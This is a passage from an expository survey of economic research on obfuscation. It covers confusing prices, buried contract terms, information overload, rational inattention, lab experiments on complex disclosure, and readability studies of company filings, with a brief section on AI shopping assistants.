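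Ellison and Ellison compared the company's markups with the markups they would expect given buyers' sensitivity to price. The third column of the table also accounts for the upgrades. A shop that cuts its advertised price draws bargain hunters who rarely pay for a better product, so selling upgrades makes price cuts less attractive.

| Type of module | Markup expected from price sensitivity alone | Markup expected once upgrades are included | Actual markup |
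|---|---|---|---|
| 128MB PC100 | 4.2% | 8.3% | 7.7% |
| 128MB PC133 | 3.6% | 12.8% | 11.5% |
| 256MB PC100 | 6.3% | 10.9% | 12.7% |
| 256MB PC133 | 4.7% | 11.4% | 15.8% |

The actual markups were about two to three times as high as price sensitivity alone would imply. Most of the difference comes from upgrades, which would raise markups even if buyers correctly guessed every price. The markups are therefore weak evidence of how much sellers gained from confusion. Confusion may also have made buyers less sensitive to price, but Ellison and Ellison could not measure this effect.

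People's choices between the company's two shops, which sold identical products, are better evidence of confusion. Buyers of medium- and high-quality modules were more likely to use the shop that ranked higher for low-quality ones, which they weren't buying. That ranking should not have mattered if they had known all the prices, but it influenced them about as much as the price of the module they bought.

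Some buyers on Pricewatch still found very low prices, contrary to the extreme prediction that obfuscation cancels every gain from faster searching. Ellison and Wolitzky suggest that the reason may be the cost of devising good obfuscation.

### Laboratory markets and complex investments

An experiment can rule out innocent reasons for complex prices by making every product identical. *Price Complexity in Laboratory Markets* (Beckett, 2024), a study for the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, did this with 216 participants, mostly students. Each market had two sellers and two buyers. An object cost its seller 100 tokens and was worth 800 to any buyer. Sellers set either one price or a list of 8 or 16 smaller prices, which buyers had to add up themselves. The smaller prices had no other meaning, so splitting the total could not serve anyone's needs.

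| | One price | 8 parts | 16 parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers choosing the more expensive seller | 1.2% | 12.3% | 17.8% |
| Average price sellers asked, in tokens | 180.8 | 266.1 | 292.5 |
| Average price buyers paid, in tokens | 159.4 | 236.4 | 271.9 |

In theory, the two sellers should undercut each other until the price is between 100 and 102 tokens in all three versions. Prices were well above that even with a single price, so complexity is not the only reason competition fell short. But splitting a single price into 16 parts raised the average price paid by 71%. Beckett's estimates also show that complexity weakened the incentive to undercut. Once one seller had set a low price, the other could often earn most by charging more and making its price complicated.

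A second experiment tested whether competition helps. Buyers paid 69% more in the complex markets than in the simple ones when there were two sellers, and 38% more when there were four. Contrary to what Carlin's model might suggest, adding sellers reduced the harm, but it did not remove it. Buyers failed to choose the cheapest seller 9.9% of the time with two sellers and 20.1% with four. Part of that increase is expected, since a buyer choosing at random would be wrong half the time with two sellers and three-quarters of the time with four.

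Earlier experiments also found that complexity leads to mistakes, but the evidence that it always raises prices is weaker. Chioveanu and Zhou cite work by Kalaycı and Potters (2011) in which buyers made worse choices when products had more attributes. Beckett describes a 2015 experiment by Kalaycı that allowed up to three price components. Buyers made more mistakes when sellers chose complex prices, but there was only limited evidence that the more expensive sellers chose more complexity. *Does product complexity matter for competition in experimental retail markets?* (2011) found no significant effect of product complexity on prices, but did find some signs that complex products could lead people to buy more than they otherwise would.

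The innocent explanation is harder to dismiss for retail structured products, which are investments that banks sell to households, with returns set by a formula often based on share prices. Celerier and Vallee (2015) describe a long-standing view that complex securities spread risk better and match what investors want. Banks may also use complexity to shroud some features, raise search costs or offer the high returns that some investors look for. Because a complicated formula changes the investment as well as making it harder to evaluate, it is difficult to tell a bank's motive from sales or prices alone. Beckett avoids this problem by using identical objects.

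### AI assistants that search for prices

The economist Michael Grubb lists several possible remedies for confusing prices. Regulators could require sellers to state a single number, or someone could tell buyers what each option is likely to cost them, or choose for them. An AI shopping assistant could do the last two, and it could compare many sellers without getting tired.

An assistant's effect on prices in Ellison and Wolitzky's first model depends on which part of the search it takes over. If it only speeds up steps that sellers don't control, such as finding shops, the lamp shops would add the saved minutes back and keep their prices the same. If it finds every final price, its users can compare shops without effort. Raising the share of lamp buyers who can do this from one third to two thirds would lower the average price from $41.59 to $24.14. The other buyers would also pay less,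 but each visit would take them at least 43 minutes instead of 29. Lower prices elsewhere would make a second quote more valuable, so shops would have to make visits longer to deter buyers from getting one.

The larger benefit depends on the assistant finding the right price, and sellers have an incentive to prevent that. In 2001, Ellison and Ellison searched for a memory module on Yahoo! Shopping, which automatically collected prices from shops' pages. The five cheapest results came from merchants who had got the software to read their price as zero. A person who clicked through could easily see the real price, which was 50% to 100% higher than on Pricewatch. Current AI systems understand web pages much better than that software did, but an assistant that only reads websites could still be unable to find a price available only by phone.

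AI assistants could do more about the poor products at the top of Pricewatch's list. Pricewatch users couldn't search for a decent module with reasonable shipping and return terms, so they searched for the cheapest one and then checked a few shops. A seller with a good product and fair terms would have appeared below dozens of cheaper offers. An assistant that reads the terms as well as the price could find that seller.

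## Limited attention and information overload

In the buried contract, the lender states the fee plainly on one page of 200. The other 199 pages may all be true and easy to understand, but they make the borrower less likely to reach the sentence about the fee.

Suppose the borrower has time to read ten pages and picks them at random. They are certain to see the fee in a ten-page contract, but the chance falls to 50% in a 20-page contract and 5% in a 200-page one. If 20 borrowers with the same 200-page contract each read ten random pages, there is a 64% chance that at least one of them finds the fee. If they divided the pages among themselves, one of them would be certain to find it.

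Most people decide what to read in a document by searching for words, looking at headings or checking its length, and the lender's choices affect how well each of these methods works.

| How the borrower reads ten pages of a 200-page contract | Chance of finding the fee |
|---|---|
| At random | 5% |
| At random, when the fee appears on two pages | 10% |
| At random, when working out the fee takes three clauses on separate pages | About 1 in 11,000 |
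| By searching for "fee", when 60 pages contain the word | 17% |
| By heading, when any of three ten-page sections could contain the fee | 33% |
| By heading, when the fee is in the section called "Fees" | 100% |
| By heading, when the fee is not in the section called "Fees" | 0% |

If the word "fee" appears only once in a contract, a borrower who searches for it can find it almost as easily in a long contract as in a short one. The search fails if the lender has called the fee a "service charge", and it doesn't help borrowers who don't know there might be a fee. Headings save the most time when they are accurate, but a misleading heading leaves borrowers worse off than if they had read at random.

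A long contract can be a warning. Suppose half of all lenders include a harmful clause in their contracts, and 80% of these lenders use long contracts, compared with 40% of the others. A borrower who receives a long contract should raise their estimate of the chance of a harmful clause from 50% to 67%. If every lender's contract is long, perhaps because the law requires many disclosures, the borrower learns nothing from the length.

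In other situations, a longer disclosure is reassuring. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) models a hedge fund manager who can cut off part of a track record before showing it to an investor. The manager tends to show longer records, although length has no value in itself. In *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data* (2022), a sender supports an exaggerated claim with a large body of true evidence. For example, a company with 200 product trials, half of them successful, could delete 33 failures and report a 60% success rate in 167 trials. Someone who doesn't know how many trials there were can't tell this from an honest report. Having more data therefore helps the sender even if the data contain nothing new.

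### Rational inattention

Economists often model the choice of what to read with a theory called rational inattention. It goes back to Sims (2003), in *Implications of rational inattention*, who assumed that what people observe can influence their actions only through a channel of limited capacity. Many later models replace this fixed limit with a cost per unit of information. In the standard version, which Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt (2021), in *Rational Inattention*, review, the receiver chooses what to learn so as to maximise

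expected payoff − λ × *I*.

Here *I* is the mutual information between the facts and the receiver's action, which measures how much uncertainty the receiver expects to remove. λ is the cost of removing one unit.

Suppose a borrower is choosing between two lenders that are identical except that one has a hidden $400 fee, and each is equally likely to be the one with the fee. Learning for certain which lender charges it removes log 2, or about 0.69 units, of uncertainty. The theory implies that the borrower will remain partly uncertain and choose the better lender with probability 1/(1 + e^(−400/λ)).

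| Cost per unit of information (λ) | Chance of choosing the better lender | Average loss to the fee | Cost of the attention paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 98% | $7 | $60 |
| $200 | 88% | $48 | $66 |
| $400 | 73% | $108 | $44 |
| $800 | 62% | $151 | $24 |

As attention gets more expensive, the borrower buys less of it and makes more mistakes. A borrower may also rationally pay no attention at all to a danger that seems unlikely. Suppose a loan is worth $100 to the borrower without a hidden fee and costs them $300 with one, and that the borrower puts the chance of a hidden fee at *q*. They will sign without checking if

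(1 − *q*) × e^(−100/λ) + *q* × e^(300/λ) ≤ 1.

At a λ of $100, borrowers ignore the fee if they think the chance of it applying is 3% or less. At $200, they ignore it if they think the chance is about 10% or less. A lender who can raise λ can therefore stop some careful borrowers from checking.

But in the basic theory, checking the fee in the buried contract takes no more effort than checking it in the plain one, unless the extra pages raise λ. The receiver can get any kind of information about the fee, and the effort required depends only on how much uncertainty that information removes. Bloedel and Segal's *Persuading a Rationally Inattentive Agent* is closer to real reading, because its receivers need effort to take in what the sender has written. UCLA Economics' *Designing Disclosure for an Inattentive Audience* illustrates it with an online shop, which influences what its customers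 attend to by choosing what to display.

### Investors who miss a footnote

A simpler approach is to assume that some people miss a fact and ask what follows. Hirshleifer and Teoh (2002), in *Limited Attention, Information Disclosure, and Financial Reporting*, do this for the stock market. In their model, a fraction *f* of investors neglects some piece of public information. The share price is then a weighted average:

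price = κ × (value according to investors who missed the fact) + (1 − κ) × (value according to those who noticed it).

If both groups think the share is equally risky, κ equals *f*. For example, if a share looks worth $10 to the 40% of investors who missed a footnote about a debt, and $8 to the 60% who read it, the price is $8.80. Those who read it could profit by betting against the share, but the risk keeps them from betting enough to bring the price down to $8. If the investors who missed the footnote also think the share is less risky, they buy more of it and have more influence on the price. If they estimate half the variance that the others do, their weight rises to 57% and the price to $9.14.

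The model's main application is to "pro forma" earnings, which companies calculate by leaving out costs they consider exceptional. In one announcement, the technology company JDS Uniphase reported a pro forma profit of $160 million. About 1,000 words later, it disclosed that it had lost $1.3 billion under standard accounting rules. The first few lines of such announcements tend to shape the news stories about them.

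Pro forma earnings can still be useful because they can leave out losses, such as those from a factory fire, that might lower this year's profit but have little bearing on next year's. In Hirshleifer and Teoh's model, pro forma reports make investors too optimistic on average but can bring share prices closer to their true value. Moving a fact into the headline figure doesn't always correct investors' error. When companies disclose the cost of employees' stock options without counting it as an expense, inattentive investors overvalue the companies. Counting the full cost immediately would make these investors undervalue the companies instead.

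Hirshleifer and Teoh treat *f* as fixed, but they note that people miss less when they put more effort into a subject. If investors have a fixed amount of time, each additional disclosure leaves less effort for the others. More footnotes could therefore raise *f* for the footnote that matters.

### Overload on purpose

Persson (2018), in *Attention manipulation and information overload*, models sellers who exploit buyers' limited attention. The buyer can study only a limited number of topics in depth, set at two for simplicity. Before choosing them, the buyer receives short notices, each about one topic. The buyer doesn't know which topics matter, and checking whether a notice is relevant takes effort.

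Suppose only one topic matters for whether a product is worth buying. The buyer is already inclined to buy, so learning about it could only put her off. Without regulation, the seller would not mention it. If the law requires a notice about it, the seller sends that notice together with many irrelevant ones. With 199 irrelevant notices, a buyer who picks two topics at random has a 1% chance of picking the one that matters. If she checks the notices one by one, she finds it after about 100 checks on average. As notices become cheaper to send, the seller sends more of them, until she gives up looking and knows no more than she would have without the law.

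Unravelling depends on buyers being suspicious of sellers who hide information, but that suspicion doesn't protect this buyer. Even if she realises that the seller is flooding her with notices, she can't infer anything about the product from the flood. The seller doesn't know what she would conclude from the relevant topic, only that further study might change her mind, so a seller whose product suits her has the same reason to flood her as one whose product doesn't.

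The result depends on whether the buyer would buy without further information. If she wouldn't, the seller draws her attention to the topics most likely to change her mind and works to explain them. The same company might write a clear brochure for people who haven't decided and a long contract for those about to sign.

A rule requiring clear explanations would not fully solve the problem, because the seller can also change the product, which Persson calls complexification. A landlord could split a $400 charge into 40 charges of $10 for maintenance, parking, laundry and so on, and describe each one clearly. A tenant who studies two of them learns of only $20 in charges, which probably won't change their decision. The example relies on Persson's assumption that one component reveals nothing about the others, but a real tenant who finds two unexpected charges might suspect that there are more.

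Sellers can also cause overload without meaning to. In another version of the model, each seller offers a different product and wants the buyer's attention. When it is expensive to approach her, only sellers with good products do so. As the cost falls, she first benefits from more choice, but then sellers with worse products join. If only two of 100 offers are good, screening them all may not be worth the effort, in which case she picks at random and usually gets a bad one. Sellers then have little reason to improve their products, since buyers can't find the better ones.

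Persson proves these results mathematically and supports them with examples. A Pew Health Group study of checking accounts at the ten largest American banks found a median disclosure statement of 111 pages, and none of the banks gave key fee information on a single page. This is consistent with deliberate overload, but legal requirements and cautious lawyers can also produce long documents. There is also experimental evidence of overload. In a 1974 study by Jacoby, Speller and Kohn Berning, people were worse at picking the best product when there were many brands with a lot of information about each. Some of this decline would occur by chance, because a random choice is less likely to be the best when there are more brands. A companion study found that people spent less time processing the information once there was too much of it.

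### Leaving things out to help the reader

Lipnowski, Mathevet and Wei (2020), in *Attention Management*, show that a sender who wants the reader to decide well can be right to provide less information, even if the reader is rational and free to ignore any of it. The sender in their model cares about the quality of the reader's decision but not about the effort it takes. Providing everything is always best if there is only one issue to learn about, but if there are several, the sender may do better by withholding some information so that the reader concentrates on the rest.

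*Optimal Attention Management* (2020), by the same economists, uses the example of a teacher preparing a student for an exam. The correct answer to each question is true (1), uncertain (0) or false (−1). The student can give any number between −1 and 1 and loses marks according to the square of the error. Studying also takes attention, which reduces the student's payoff by κ times the squared distance between their beliefs before and after studying.

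Suppose the three answers are equally common and κ is 1. If the teacher reveals everything, the student learns to separate true from false but doesn't bother to identify the uncertain questions. If the teacher reveals only whether an answer is "true" or "not true", the student learns that distinction perfectly.

| | Teacher provides everything | Teacher reveals only "true" or "not true" |
|---|---|---|
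| Student's answer to a true question | 2/3 | 1 |
| Student's answer to an uncertain question | 2/3 or −2/3, half the time each | −1/2 |
| Student's answer to a false question | −2/3 | −1/2 |
| Average squared error | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| Average attention cost | 0.22 | 0.33 |

The student does better on the exam with less information, but also works harder. For the student, the extra effort must outweigh the improvement, because a student with all the information could have chosen to learn only "true" or "not true". Withholding information therefore helps only by the teacher's standard, which leaves out effort. That standard makes sense when a mistake also affects others, as with a doctor's treatment decisions. Lipnowski and colleagues also cite work by Lester, Persico and Visschers in which judges reduce sentencing errors by keeping some evidence from a jury with limited attention.

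### Competing for an inattentive reader

Competition can lead even self-interested senders to provide all the information the reader wants. In *Competing to Persuade a Rationally Inattentive Agent* (Jain and Whitmeyer, 2020), two drug companies each decide how much a doctor can learn about their drug. Each drug is good with probability μ, and the doctor must prescribe one of them. Doctors can't read everything. Jain and Whitmeyer cite an estimate that skimming a single month's research relevant to general practice would take 600 hours.

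Let *k* be the cost of attention in this model. If *k* is above 1/2, there is an equilibrium in which both companies provide full information exactly when

1/(4*k*) ≤ μ ≤ 1 − 1/(4*k*).

With a *k* of 1, this means any μ from 25% to 75%. If μ is 50%, the doctor studies one drug until the chance that it is good rises to 75% or falls to 25%. They prescribe that drug in the first case and its unstudied rival in the second. This gives patients a good drug 62.5% of the time, compared with 50% if the doctor chose at random.

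If the company whose drug the doctor studies holds something back, the doctor can study the rival instead and choose equally well. The first company's chance of being chosen doesn't change, so it gains nothing from holding back. But if studying a drug takes so little effort that the doctor wants to study both, the company whose drug is studied second can gain by limiting what the doctor learns about it. If studying takes no effort, the first company can also gain by leaving a little doubt about a bad drug, because the doctor will then check the rival and may find that it is bad too. If studying takes any effort, such a small doubt isn't enough to make the doctor check the rival.

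Full information is not guaranteed, because there is always another equilibrium in which neither company provides any information and the doctor doesn't look for any. It also requires more than one company. When there is only one, a doctor who is already inclined to prescribe its drug learns nothing, and one who needs persuading learns less than they would like.

Several assumptions explain why these models reach such different conclusions about extra information.

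| Model | What the sender wants | Cost of passing over irrelevant material | Effect of providing more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persson, one seller | To keep a buyer from reconsidering | The buyer must check what is relevant | The buyer misses what matters |
| Persson, many sellers | Attention for its own product | The buyer must check which offers are good | Better choices at first, then worse ones |
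| Lipnowski and colleagues | The best decision, ignoring effort | None | Can distract the reader if there are several issues |
| Jain and Whitmeyer | To be chosen over one rival | None | The reader learns all they want if attention is expensive enough |

The most important difference is whether irrelevant material takes up the reader's time or attention. Jain and Whitmeyer's doctor can choose which questions to read about and how much to read on each. If the doctor first had to find the relevant trial among thousands of pages, a company could presumably overload the doctor as Persson's seller does. It also matters that the doctor can turn to a rival drug for the same condition, while Persson's seller has no rival. Persson's assumptions are closer to reality for the borrower with 200 pages and half an hour, unless another lender offers a similar loan with a contract that is easy to check.

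### Weak facts that dilute a strong one

Additional facts can hide an important one even from people who read everything. Nisbett, Zukier and Lemley described this dilution effect in 1981. In their experiments, people made less extreme predictions about a person when useful information came mixed with irrelevant details, even though the details gave no reason to discount the useful information.

Sivanathan and Kakkar (2017) found a similar effect in drug advertisements. People who heard about both serious and minor side effects judged the side effects to be less severe overall, and the drug more attractive, than people who heard only about the serious ones. A company can therefore make a drug seem safer by disclosing its minor side effects along with the serious ones. Similarly, Hirshleifer and Teoh report that when people in experiments learn to predict an outcome from several clues, irrelevant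 clues make them rely less on the relevant ones.

One possible explanation is that people average where they should add. Suppose a drug can cause a stroke, with a severity of 9, as well as tiredness (2) and a dry mouth (1). Someone who averages would rate the stroke alone at 9 and all three side effects together at 4. But a drug that causes all three is worse than one that causes strokes just as often and has no other side effects.

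In *Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention*, Cao and Sun (2026) study a reader who averages whatever two opposing advocates disclose. The advocate who wants a lower estimate discloses everything below the current average, and the other discloses everything above it. In one example, a fifth of the evidence has the value 9 and the rest has the value 4, so the true average is 5. If each advocate can fill half of the space with the evidence it prefers, the reader's average is 6.5. It falls to 5 if every item has its own space, which stays empty when an advocate withholds the item. Assigning these spaces requires knowing in advance what evidence exists. The model also leaves out reading time.

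### Testing what happens when senders must select

When people can read only a limited amount, the sender has to choose what to show them. *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 414 students in New York. The sender saw whether an urn was red or yellow and drew balls lettered A to D from it. In a red urn, 45% of the balls were As and 10% were Ds, and in a yellow urn these shares were reversed. The sender could show the receiver at most one ball in some sessions and at most three in others. The receiver then estimated the chance that the urn was red. Senders earned more for higher estimates, and receivers earned more for accurate ones.

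The sender drew at least as many balls as they could show and at most 50, and the receiver always knew how many the sender had drawn. Someone who draws 50 balls will almost certainly find an A in either urn, so a single A should mean very little. The table gives the correlation between the urn's colour and the guesses of an ideal receiver who knows how senders behave. The predictions in brackets assume that senders always show their best balls.

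| Balls drawn by the sender | Correlation when showing one ball | Correlation when showing up to three |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the maximum shown | 0.46 (0.44) | 0.73 (0.69) |
| 10 | 0.43 (0.38) | 0.82 (0.84) |
| 50 | 0.38 (0.06) | 0.39 (0.22) |

Letting the sender show three balls instead of one made messages much more informative when there were ten to choose from, but made almost no difference with 50. A summary with room for more facts may therefore be little better if its writer has very many to choose from.

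Messages from senders with 50 balls were still more informative than predicted, because some senders passed up the chance to mislead. About 17% of the senders who drew 50 balls and could show three were what Farina and colleagues call deception averse. They showed their best balls when the urn was red but often their worst when it was yellow. They earned about 51 points per round, compared with 65 for senders who consistently showed their best.

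Receivers partly understood the problem. When they saw a single A, their average guess was 82% if the sender had drawn one ball and 64% if the sender had drawn 50. But when the sender had drawn 50, they lowered their guesses for messages of the same quality by only about two-thirds as much as they should have.

Requiring senders to use all the available space would not have helped much, because they already filled at least 95% of it when they had 10 or 50 balls. The experiment resembles a situation in which a lender knows that the borrower will read only the first ten pages and chooses what to put there. It doesn't test whether extra pages hide a fact, since receivers had time to look at every ball.

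In another laboratory experiment, *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning*, senders had either one or two attributes they could disclose. They revealed more bad news when there were two, because they expected receivers to become suspicious if they disclosed only one. But the receivers did not become more suspicious.

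## Complicated reports from senders who must tell the truth

Senders in the urn experiment could leave evidence out. In Jin, Luca and Martin's *Complex Disclosure*, every sender had to report the whole truth and could choose only how hard the report was to read.

In the experiment, at Harvard Business School, 294 participants played 30 rounds in random pairs. In each round, the computer drew a secret number from 1 to 10 and showed it to the sender, who chose a report length between 1 and 20. The receiver then saw that many computer-generated numbers between −10 and 10, which added up to the secret number, so a report of length 1 showed the secret number itself. At length 5, a 3 might appear as 7, −4, 9, −10 and 1. The receiver had 60 seconds to guess the secret number, without paper or a calculator. As in the silence experiment by the same economists, receivers earned more for accurate guesses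 and senders for high ones. After each round, both players learned the secret number, the report length and the guess.

Senders used more than five numbers in their reports 57% of the time. If receivers had been suspicious enough of long reports, every sender with a number above 1 would have reported it plainly.

| Secret number | Reports with 15 to 20 numbers | Reports with 1 to 5 numbers | Average error in guesses after 15 to 20 numbers |
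|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 15% | +1.13 |
| 2 | 72% | 12% | +0.71 |
| 3 | 62% | 19% | +0.43 |
| 4 | 49% | 28% | +0.25 |
| 5 | 39% | 34% | +0.22 |
| 6 | 25% | 46% | +0.04 |
| 7 | 20% | 58% | −0.46 |
| 8 | 14% | 71% | −0.68 |
| 9 | 13% | 73% | −0.98 |
| 10 | 9% | 80% | −1.08 |

Long reports led receivers to guess too high when the secret number was low and too low when it was high, and most senders wrote long reports for low numbers and short ones for high numbers. For reports of the maximum length, the secret number averaged 3.5 and the guess averaged 4.1. Part of that gap arose because the computer entered a random guess for anyone who ran out of time, which happened with about 10% of these reports. Without those rounds, which the last column of the table also leaves out, guesses after the longest reports were still 0.48 too high on average.

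Some senders passed up the gain. When the secret number was 3 or less, they used five or fewer numbers 16% of the time, and practice did not change this. When they played as receivers, these senders were somewhat more likely to guess one too high after a plain report, perhaps to reward honesty.

### Suspicious receivers who still guessed too high

After the last round, Jin and colleagues asked participants to estimate the average secret number behind reports with 16 to 20 numbers. The true average was 3.6, and the average estimate was 2.5. Only 12.6% of participants were naive, meaning their estimate was too high. Most people were more suspicious than they needed to be, yet the average guess after such reports was 4.2.

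Overconfidence is one way to explain this. In some sessions, 160 participants also took a test with four sums of 20 numbers each, and 33.8% of them thought they had solved more than they had.

Overconfident receivers can understand exactly what senders are doing and still guess too high. Suppose a receiver adds up 20 numbers correctly 70% of the time and otherwise gets each of the nine wrong answers equally often. The receiver's total for one report is 7. In the experiment, the secret number was 7 in only about 5% of reports with 15 or more numbers, so the receiver may well have added wrong. The chance that the secret number really is 7 is about 53%, and the receiver would earn most by guessing 6. A receiver who believed they were right 90% of the time would put the chance at 81% and guess 7.

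To estimate how much each cause contributed, Jin and colleagues modelled a receiver who adds up the numbers, sometimes incorrectly, and combines the total with a belief about which senders write long reports. They took the pattern of mistakes from the arithmetic test and varied the rest. The table shows how far the average guess was from the truth. The last column measures how well each version of the model predicted individual guesses, and values closer to zero are better.

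| | Numbers 1 to 3 | Numbers 4 to 7 | Numbers 8 to 10 | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual guesses | +0.77 | +0.10 | −0.89 | |
| Model with correct beliefs | +0.71 | −0.18 | −1.66 | −1.55 |
| With 12.6% naive receivers | +0.73 | −0.15 | −1.55 | −1.52 |
| With overconfidence | +0.75 | +0.02 | −0.90 | −1.27 |
| With both | +0.76 | +0.03 | −0.89 | −1.27 |

Ordinary mistakes account for most of the error on the lowest numbers, since a wrong guess about a 1 can only be too high. Whether obfuscation lasts depends more on the middle numbers. If receivers had correct beliefs, their guesses would on average be too low when a long report concealed a number from 4 to 7. Many of those senders would then do better with a plain report, so long reports would suggest even lower numbers, and unravelling could begin. Assuming that receivers are naive barely changes the prediction that they guess too low,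 but assuming that they are overconfident reverses it. Adding naivety to a model that already includes overconfidence does not improve the fit.

The estimates rely on self-reports. Participants earned nothing for accurate answers about their beliefs, and some who expressed suspicion at the end may have been naive while playing. In the first version of the paper, Jin, Luca and Martin attributed the overly high guesses to overconfidence alone. The published version allows for either overconfidence or naivety, and people with more of either bias did overestimate by more.

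### Why feedback did not end the practice

Feedback made receivers in the silence experiment more suspicious of blank messages. Feedback also helped receivers of long reports, whose average error fell from 1.27 in the first ten rounds to 1.00 in the last ten. But senders learned too, and those with a 1 lengthened their reports from 14.5 numbers to 16, while those with a 10 cut theirs from 5.8 to 2.5. In the second half of the experiment, senders with a number from 4 to 7 still wrote long reports about a third of the time.

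When senders stay silent, receivers can learn from feedback how low the withheld numbers usually are. Receivers of long reports had mostly learned that those reports also tend to hide low numbers, as their stated beliefs show. They still had to judge how far to trust their own arithmetic, and a person can dismiss a wrong total as a slip. Jin and colleagues suggest that overconfident people may learn less from their failures than from their successes.

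A further test weakly supports this explanation. Seventy participants solved another set of sums after learning how often each answer would occur. The frequencies matched those behind long reports in their session. When the correct answer was 1, their answers were 0.95 too high on average, compared with 1.33 in the game. The difference was not statistically significant, so telling people the truth about senders may not help much. Leaving out feedback also made little difference, with an average error on long reports of 1.16 in separate sessions without it and 1.13 in the main sessions.

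### Readability and poor earnings

Anyone facing a real contract or annual report can use a calculator, take longer or ask an expert. The complexity may also be innocent.

To show that complexity is strategic, a study needs to compare a report with a simpler one that conveys the same facts, or compare senders whose facts are equally hard to explain but who have different reasons to hide something. The secret-number experiment meets this test because senders could always give a plain report and chance decided who had bad news, while studies of company filings can only approximate these conditions.

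American companies' annual reports to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) grew from an average of about 30,000 words in 2000 to 42,000 in 2013. Li (2008), in *Annual report readability, current earnings, and earnings persistence*, asked whether companies with poor results write longer and less readable ones. The measure of readability was the Fog index, an estimate of the years of education someone needs to understand a text on first reading:

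Fog = 0.4 × (words per sentence + percentage of words with three or more syllables).

A text with 28 words per sentence and 20% long words scores 19.2 on the Fog index. Li's 2006 draft found the same median score for 55,719 annual reports filed between 1994 and 2004. Editorials in the *Wall Street Journal* averaged 15.2.

Companies with lower earnings wrote less readable reports, but the difference was tiny. After adjustments for size, age and other characteristics, loss-making companies' Fog scores were 0.16 points higher than those of profitable ones. Their reports were also about 20% longer. Knowing a company's earnings hardly improved predictions of its Fog score. Li points out that managers would gain little by obscuring current earnings, since they appear in the accounts anyway.

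Li found a stronger link between readability and how long profits lasted. At companies with fairly unreadable reports (a score of 20.2), about 5 cents less of each dollar of profit recurred the next year than at companies with fairly readable ones (18.4). Managers might be using difficult language to hide that good results won't last. But temporary profits may be harder to explain, and losses showed no matching pattern, although managers would have just as much reason to obscure losses that were likely to continue.

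Li found that the link between hard-to-read reports and short-lived profits was stronger at companies with more unexercised employee stock options, where managers had more to gain from delaying bad news. The difference may reflect these incentives, but companies that pay in options may also have businesses that are harder to describe. Li also found that readability did not predict share returns over the next four years, so investors seem to have taken it into account.

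Later work suggests that the Fog index is less reliable than it seemed. Siano and Wysocki, in *Primacy of Numbers*, found that the quantity of numbers in a text explains most of the links that earlier studies reported between readability and economic outcomes. A review, *The Fog Index in Accounting Research*, concludes that such studies cannot easily separate difficult language from other sources of complexity.

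Readers can also respond to an unreadable report by consulting other sources. The American Accounting Association (2017) describes research by Asay, Elliott and Rennekamp in which investors relied more on outside information when a company's disclosures were hard to read, which at least partly offset the obfuscation. However, readable disclosures could lead investors to rely too heavily on the company's account.

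### Separating obfuscation from necessary detail

Annual reports repeat a lot of standard legal wording from year to year. Managers have more freedom over their wording in earnings calls, where they present quarterly results and then answer analysts' questions. *Financial statement comparability and managers linguistic choices in conference calls* (2023) argues that complicated language on a call is therefore more likely to be deliberate. Researchers can also compare managers' language with that of the analysts on the call, who discuss the same business but have no bad results to hide.

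Bushee, Gow and Taylor (2018), in *Linguistic Complexity in Firm Disclosures*, used these calls to estimate how much of the complexity in managers' language conveys complicated information and how much obfuscates. As expected, the gap in knowledge between better- and worse-informed investors widened with obfuscation and narrowed with informative complexity. In a summary for practitioners, Arnold (2018) reports that the obfuscating complexity reduced liquidity, the ease of trading a share without moving its price, by as much as 12%.

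This is better evidence than a Fog score alone, because it includes a check on whether complexity left investors worse informed. But it doesn't include a simpler version of the same message for comparison, and managers may know technical details that analysts don't. Technical language can also save time. Barth, Mansouri and Woebbeking (2025) found that precise language helps experts exchange information on earnings calls.

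Plain-sounding language can also be evasive. *Formal and Informal Language in Earnings Conference Calls* links informal speech by managers to lower later earnings and more disagreement among investors. Analysts and investors also tended to react negatively to such calls, which suggests they were wary. A measure based on word and sentence length could easily miss this tactic.

Complexity may not even rise steadily as performance falls. Aghamolla and Smith sorted American companies' quarterly results from 1994 to 2019 into ten groups by how the share price reacted. On four measures of complexity, reports were more complicated after very good and very bad news than after news in between. The differences were again small, about 0.15 points on the Fog index.

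Their model explains the U-shape with two kinds of investor. Everyone can see whether a report is complicated, but only sophisticated investors can understand a complicated one. A manager with excellent news wants the strongest reaction, so she includes technical detail that will convince the sophisticated investors. A manager with terrible news wants the weakest reaction, so she adds irrelevant detail. A manager with moderately bad news reports simply, because sophisticated investors would recognise obfuscation and group her company with the worst ones. In one version of this equilibrium, share prices rise on average after complicated reports, and most of those reports are informative.

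A U-shape could also arise without any strategy, since a big success and a big failure both take more explaining than an ordinary quarter. Aghamolla and Smith find that the pattern survives adjustments for unavoidable complexity, but researchers can adjust only for what they can measure. The result is most useful as a warning about studies that fit a straight line between performance and readability. A straight line averages the two ends of the U, which could be one reason Li's effect was so small.

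### Small changes that investors miss

A company can also make an important change to a document that readers think they already know. In *Lazy Prices*, Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen (2020) compared American companies' annual and quarterly filings with those from a year earlier. One of their measures divides the number of distinct words that two texts share by the number that appear in either. "We expect demand to increase" and "We expect worldwide demand to increase" share five of six words, so their similarity is 0.83.

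The medical company Baxter changed the wording of its annual report before bad news about one of its products. In the report for 2008, Baxter said that more charges related to its Colleague infusion pump were possible. In the report for 2009, it warned of "substantial additional charges, including significant asset impairments" and mentioned the pump nearly three times as often. Baxter filed this second report in February 2010, and its share price did not react. About two months later, the *New York Times* reported tighter regulation of such pumps and then a recall of Baxter's. The shares lost more than 20% in the two weeks around those articles.

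Cohen and colleagues found the same pattern across filings from 1995 to 2014. Investors who bought shares in companies that had changed their filings little, and bet against companies that had changed them a lot, would have earned an extra 0.34% to 0.58% a month after adjusting for risk. For changes to the risk factors section, the extra return was 1.88% a month. Prices reacted only later, when the news reached investors in other ways, and not when the filings came out.

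Inattention is a good explanation, because the effect was weaker when more investors had downloaded both years' reports. Investors also took in a change more easily when the text itself compared the current year with the previous one. Skilled readers may also have reasons to skip a difficult document. In *Coordinated Inattention and Disclosure Complexity*, Qu, Williams and colleagues (2024) ran an experiment in which players did better by matching each other's choices. Players who could understand an extra disclosure were less likely to study it if they thought others wouldn't understand it.

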